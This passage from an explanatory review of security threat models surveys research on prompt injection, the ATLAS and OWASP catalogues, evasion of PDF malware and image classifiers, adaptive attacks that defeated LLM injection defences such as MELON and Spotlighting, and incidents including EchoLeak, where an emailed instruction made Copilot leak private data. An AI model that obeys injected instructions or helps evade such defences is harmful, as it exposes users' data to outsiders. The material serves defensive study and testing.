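These figures add up to 36. The missing paper is probably one on identifying which model an application uses, since that goal fits none of the three categories well. Most of the integrity attacks hijacked the agent's task or its actions, and others raised the score an automated reviewer gave a piece of work. Integrity and confidentiality attacks overlap, because an attacker who wants the user's files usually has to take over the agent's actions to get them.

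Wang and colleagues also counted 17 papers on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection. These account for all 37 papers, so none covered supply-chain injection, the third entry point in their scheme. Nine of the papers assumed white-box access, and 28 assumed black-box access.

Another survey, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and shows that researchers have covered the stages of an agent's operation unevenly. About 66% of the papers dealt mainly with what the agent takes in, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with its actions, such as misusing tools or escaping from a restricted environment. The gap arises partly because the survey gives each paper one main category, and many injection papers also involve harmful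 actions. Even so, four papers seems very few, because defenders can limit an agent's actions without having to recognise every malicious email.

### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Companies are more likely to use a catalogue of threats than an academic taxonomy. One such catalogue, ATLAS, is run by the US non-profit MITRE and organised around the steps of an attack. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as getting initial access or taking data out, and a technique is a way of doing it. An analyst can use these to describe the email attack as a sequence, from planting the message to receiving the invoices.

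The catalogue grows quickly. Version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025, had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). By November 2025 there were 84 techniques and 42 case studies, as Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports, and a February 2026 update added more techniques for attacking agents. Version 5.0.0 also introduced a "technique maturity" field, which records how much evidence there is for each technique, something the axes in academic taxonomies don't record. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. The expansion announced in May 2026 included a filter for this field, so a security team can separate laboratory results from techniques with stronger evidence.

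OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, ranks risks instead. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
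7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The categories come from different axes. Prompt injection is a way in, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power than it needs, is a design fault that requires no attacker. The invoice attack could fall under all three. The list is therefore unsuitable for counting attacks, but it helps developers, who can fix a design fault without knowing who might exploit it. In the OWASP announcement of 1 September, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called this the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, and said the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

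OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December of that year, which goes further into how agents are built. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes hijacked goals, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The last two have no obvious counterpart in the ten categories above.

Chu objects that catalogues like these can put attacks that need different defences under one label. For example, Chu files two attacks under OWASP's "Insecure Plugin Design". In one, a malicious email connector secretly copied messages to an outsider, and the defence is to verify components before installing them. In the other, a project file made the coding assistant GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code, and the defence is to isolate what the tools return.

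The 2026 list has no category called "Insecure Plugin Design", so that example is out of date, but the objection still applies to "prompt injection", which covers both instructions from a dishonest user and instructions in a stranger's email. OWASP maps its 2026 categories to NIST's taxonomy and to ATLAS. A developer can use the mapping to find related attacks and mitigations, but still has to decide which attackers the application should withstand.

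## How well the axes describe security tests and real attacks

Once a developer has decided which attackers an application should withstand, testers have to imitate those attackers. The result can depend as much on how well they do this as on the application. For example, several groups attacked similar detectors of malicious PDF files under different assumptions.

### Four attacks on PDF malware detectors

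The detector behind the 0.025% figure, later named Hidost, records which structural paths from a list a file contains, such as the path from a document's root to its pages. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, assumed an attacker who knew the trained model completely but could only add content, because removing parts of a malicious file might break it.

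Researchers picked the harmless file that the detector classified most confidently and copied all its features into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files. The detector then missed 30 of the malicious files, up from 28. That is an increase of 0.04 percentage points, although the paper gives 0.025%. The same change cut a linear classifier's accuracy to about 50%.

This attacker had perfect knowledge but used it only to choose which file to copy. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, made better use of it. Their attacker could also only add content, and looked for the altered file $x$ that minimises

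$$\hat{g}(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\Big(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\Big)$$

Here $\hat{g}(x)$ is the attacker's estimate of the detector's score, which is positive for malicious files. The second term rewards similarity to $n$ known harmless files $x_i$. The function $k$ measures the similarity, $h$ sets how quickly it falls with distance, and $\lambda$ is the term's weight.

Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks looked much more robust when the attacker followed only the gradient of the score, because the score was nearly flat around most malicious files and the search stopped after a few steps. Adding the similarity term gave the search a direction, and many more files evaded detection. Without that term, a tester might have mistaken the stalled search for robustness and recommended neural networks. Attackers who had to train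 a surrogate model on 100 files did almost as well as those who knew the target model.

These detectors counted keywords instead of recording paths, so the experiment cast doubt on Hidost without testing it. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked Hidost itself. Their attacker knew nothing about the model's internals but could see the score of any file, and could alter or remove content as well as add it. The search ran in a loop:

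1. Software makes random changes to a malicious file, producing a set of variants.
2. The detector scores each variant, and a separate test checks whether it still does its damage.
3. The software keeps the most promising variants, changes them again and repeats the process.

The method found a working variant of each of the 500 malicious files in the study, and did so again against PDFrate, a detector that combines the votes of many decision trees. The attacker needs scores for many variants, and the detector must not be retrained in the meantime.

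Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, had already attacked PDFrate as a working online service. They used 100 malicious files that initially scored almost 100%.

| Attack | Target | What the attacker knew | Permitted changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Šrndić and Laskov, 2013 | Hidost | Everything | Additions | 2 more files missed out of 5,000 |
| Biggio and colleagues | Keyword detectors | Everything, or the features and classifier type | Up to 50 added keywords | High evasion rates, including on nonlinear models |
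| Šrndić and Laskov, 2014 | PDFrate | The features | Free control of a sixth of the features, increases to another sixth | Median score fell to about 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Hidost | Scores of submitted files | Any that kept the malware working | All 500 files got through |

The two attacks on Hidost differ in knowledge, constraints and method, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. But they do show that "worst case" is an incomplete description. The 2013 attacker was a worst case for knowledge but a mild case for constraints, and none of the axes measures the quality of the attack. Extra knowledge made little difference in the PDFrate study, where having the training data and knowing the type of classifier lowered the median score only from 33% to 28%.

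PDFrate's designers had suggested defending it by adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this stopped the expected attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% when they used a different one.

### Testing defences for image classifiers

Defences for image classifiers repeatedly failed in the same way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all meant to withstand white-box attackers. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to attackers. Under the threat model each defence's designers had chosen, the researchers defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

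One way to spoil a gradient is to clean up the image with some function $g$ before classifying it. If $g$ rounds off the pixel values, for instance, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it goes nowhere. But the cleaned image has to look like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can therefore run the image through $g$ as normal and then calculate the gradient as though $g$ weren't there:

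$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Other defences alter each image at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable. Averaging the gradient over many random alterations solves that problem.

These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defended models and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy. These figures come from different datasets and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

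Athalye and colleagues also explain how to spot a faulty test. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack works better than the white-box one, the white-box attack is getting stuck. This is one of the most practical uses of the knowledge axis, since a tester can compare the two results without knowing the model's true robustness.

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences in 2017 came with adaptive tests, in which the attacker plans for the defence, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then got around all thirteen recent defences they examined, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests.

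Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others optimised a loss that measured success poorly, so even its best possible value didn't guarantee a wrong answer from the model. In the notation for attacks as optimisation problems, the testers had the right knowledge $\theta$ and constraints $\Phi$ but the wrong objective $\mathcal{A}$. For some defences, a query attack that ignored the gradient worked better, even though the attacker knew every parameter. The successful attacks were generally simpler than the ones they replaced.

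### Testing defences for language models

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warned that research on language models risked repeating this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that it had largely done so. Many designers had tested their defences on fixed lists of known jailbreaks and injections, or with standard automated attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

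The researchers attacked twelve defences with methods that share a basic loop of proposing text, scoring the response, keeping the best attempts and revising them. In some versions, a language model wrote the proposals. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
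| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
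| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Attack success rates against most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

The results for MELON show how much adaptive attackers gain from search effort and how much from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from a document and not from the user. An attacker who didn't know about this second run still succeeded 76% of the time by searching hard. Knowing exactly how the defence worked raised this to 95%. Most of the attacker's success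 therefore came from effort, which isn't one of the usual axes.

Tests like these measure whether a determined attacker can succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not limit computing power or study how few resources the same attacks would need. Their automated attacks on the screening classifiers also received each classifier's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would rarely see. Nasr and colleagues still consider such classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

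### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of this research assumes a skilled, patient attacker with plenty of access. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. Their evidence includes entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. Another 2023 paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack.

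The argument is strongest for network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders don't have the detector's parameters and can't normally query it. The features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them independently. On this view, the practical danger comes from simple changes made blindly, and a resource-intensive defence against gradient attacks would not be worthwhile.

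Failing to find such attackers is fairly weak evidence that they don't exist, because criminals rarely publish their methods and a malicious file altered using gradients may look much like one altered by trial and error. The larger problem is that an attacker can do very well without gradients, as Xu and colleagues did against Hidost. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the same objection and suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Gradients often just help a tester find the same weaknesses faster.

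The 2013 PDF study reports that the number of malicious PDFs submitted to VirusTotal jumped from about 2,000 a week to about 5,000 in October 2012. Many of the files seem to have come from one source that made variants through random changes. The detector, Hidost, missed all 1,842 files in a group with exactly the same structure, because that structure fell just on the harmless side of its boundary. Hidost's miss rate for that week was 37%.

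These files did far more harm to Hidost than the attack its designers had built to beat it, even though the detector was still an experiment and nobody had aimed the files at it. Hidost learned to recognise them in the following weeks, once they entered its training data. A crude real attack can expose a weakness that a more sophisticated test has missed.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, reports real cases of both evasion and poisoning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that attackers have options other than altering inputs to fool the model.

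### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked what access outsiders have to systems in use. From April to July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, 201 of whom completed the anonymous 43-question questionnaire. About half had models in production. The table shows how many said that third parties had the access required for each attack.

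| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Backdoor | The training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Black-box evasion | The model's inputs, sometimes its outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | The model's inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The model's inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

Every type of attack was possible in some setting, but Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do too much. For example, in 13 of the 16 poisoning papers they considered, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. In the survey, companies tended to get either a large share of their data from public sources or none.

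The figures may understate attackers' access to training data. About 72% of participants said that outsiders couldn't access theirs, but at least 42% of that group had collected some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it first. Almost half of all participants fine-tuned models from other suppliers, which gives attackers another way to reach the system.

The survey also found that most black-box evasion papers described attacks that need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. Participants usually allowed fewer than 100 queries, an unlimited number or none at all. The 4.8% figure understates how often these attacks would work, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the owner allows more, as about 24% of participants did.

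The sample has other limits. The researchers recruited participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts. Each system counts once, however many users it has. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about applications built on language models, where anyone who can send an email may be able to supply input to the model.

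### Realistic attackers or the worst case?

Grosse and colleagues want threat models to include cost, because attackers have no reason to act unless they expect to gain. As a rough rule, an attack is worthwhile when

$$p \cdot B > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $B$ is what the attacker gains from it and $C$ is the cost of trying.

Suppose a phishing campaign has a 90% chance of getting past a filter and would earn $500 if it did. The attacker should be willing to spend up to $450. If a new filter raises the cost of finding a message that works from $20 to $600, the campaign is no longer profitable. A worst-case test would still show attackers succeeding 90% of the time, so the owner might discard a filter that would deter this attacker. But it wouldn't deter a spy who values the same mailbox at a million dollars.

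The main argument for worst-case testing is that nobody can list all the attackers a system will face. A claim that a defence is robust covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, and one successful attack is enough to refute it. An estimate of the typical attacker can also go out of date quickly, whereas a defence that withstands a stronger attacker should withstand weaker ones too.

Both sides are partly right, but tests should treat constraints differently from effort and knowledge. Attackers can find out how a defence works and put more effort into beating it, but they can't control every pixel a car's camera sees. Constraints can also be too strict, as in the early PDF tests, which didn't let the attacker remove content even though this turned out to be feasible.

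Capable AI systems strengthen the case for assuming a skilled and patient attacker. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own careful analysis. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues gave the paper and code for a defence called MELON to an automated attacker that used a language model, and the model quickly found a way around it.

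In the 2026 experiments by Hofer and colleagues, upgrading the attacker's own model from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 made attacks on a small model far more successful without requiring more skill from the person running them. Stronger models than GPT-5 have since appeared. In the phishing example, an AI system that found a working message for $30 would make the campaign profitable again.

Automated attacks did not fully match human ones in the 2025 tests. On a selected set of cases, the human participants together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with one program, and a real attacker may find the program much easier to obtain.

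AI helps attackers less with access. A language model can write a thousand variants of a malicious file, but it can't obtain scores from a detector that shows outsiders nothing. Arguments that attackers lack skill or time will therefore probably become outdated sooner than survey results about what outsiders can access.

### Three incidents on every axis

The axes come mostly from research, so they are worth testing on incidents involving real products. Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Two days after the release, Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote on the company's blog that some users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, but he did not explain what the vulnerability was. Press reports showed that users had produced some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat them.

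In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that they could get malware past Cylance's antivirus product. They had studied the product closely and found that its model was strongly biased towards a particular video game. Adding text strings from the game to a malicious file could make the product classify it as safe. This worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

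EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email and leak private data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said that no customers had been affected.

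| Axis | Tay (2016) | Cylance (2019) | EchoLeak (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Training-time if Tay learned from the messages; deployment-time if it repeated them | Deployment-time | Deployment-time |
| Goal | Integrity or misuse; the result was also a loss of availability | Integrity | Privacy, by way of integrity |
| Attack specificity | Indiscriminate | Indiscriminate: any malicious file | Targeted: the data of a chosen recipient |
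| Error specificity | Loose: any offensive message | No distinction with two classes | Specific: output that carries data out |
| Knowledge | Black-box | Close to white-box | Black-box for the model, detailed for its safeguards |
| Constraints | Any text a user could send | Malware had to keep working | The text of an email, which had to pass filters |
| Position | Users | Author of a file that the product scans | Third party |
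| Who did it | Hostile users | Researchers | Researchers |

The Cylance case fits the axes best, perhaps because they were designed for attacks like evading a malware detector. Tay is harder to classify. If the chatbot learned abuse from its users, the remedy is to filter what it learns from, but if it only repeated what they typed, removing one feature would have stopped those messages. Microsoft's public account doesn't make clear which explanation matters more, although many publications, including NIST's, cite Tay as an example of poisoning.

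EchoLeak shows a weakness in the usual levels of knowledge, which mostly cover what an attacker knows about the model. The researchers didn't need Copilot's parameters, but they had to understand the filter that looks for injected instructions, how Copilot chooses which emails to retrieve, and the rules about which web addresses it can contact. Calling the attack "black-box" is accurate for the model but leaves out what they had to learn about the rest of the system, which was most of the work.

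As Apruzzese and colleagues would expect, none of the three incidents required gradients. But the Cylance researchers knew a great deal about their target, so attackers who use simple methods don't always lack knowledge. Three well-known cases, two of them research, can't show how common any kind of attack is.

### Axes that depend on one another

Two timings, four goals, two kinds of attack specificity, two kinds of error specificity and three levels of knowledge would give 96 classes of attack if the axes were independent. Many of these combinations can't occur or aren't distinct. For instance, error specificity makes no difference when a classifier has only two output classes, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who only wants to know whether a record was in the training data.

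Different kinds of access also tend to occur together. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 39.5% of participants let outsiders send inputs to the model and 49.1% let them see outputs. If these decisions were unrelated, about 19% would allow both, but at least 32.8% did. Another 25.1% gave no access to anything. Testers who vary each kind of access separately will therefore spend much of their time on combinations that few real systems have.

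An attacker's knowledge can also change during an attack. Biggio and Roli note that an attacker who knows little can begin with a privacy attack to learn more about the model. For example, they might copy a malware detector in a black-box privacy attack, then use the copy to evade the original in an integrity attack, now with far more knowledge. A threat model should therefore record the attacker's goal and knowledge separately for each stage.

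### Resources, harm and recovery

The biggest omission is the attacker's resources. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks by running time, but money, skill, accounts and the quality of the attacker's own AI model can also change the outcome. For example, a per-account request limit that would stop a lone hobbyist would barely affect distillers who spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

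The axes don't describe how severe the harm is either. An error-generic attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman, which Athalye and colleagues consider hardly meaningful. That mistake counts as much on these axes as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In their ImageNet tests, they therefore required the attack to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, but the choice of class is only a rough guide to harm.

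An attack's severity depends heavily on the system around the model. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for software flaws. The email used in that attack would do much less damage to an assistant without access to private files, even though the attacker's timing, knowledge and constraints would be the same.

The axes don't cover recovery either. Microsoft could fix Copilot on its own servers, and Hidost caught the variants from October 2012 after retraining on them. An owner can't recall a model whose weights are already on other people's computers, so a single successful attack on it may keep working for years. Two systems with the same attack success rate in a test can therefore carry very different risks, depending on how soon the owner would notice an attack and how quickly a fix would reach everyone.
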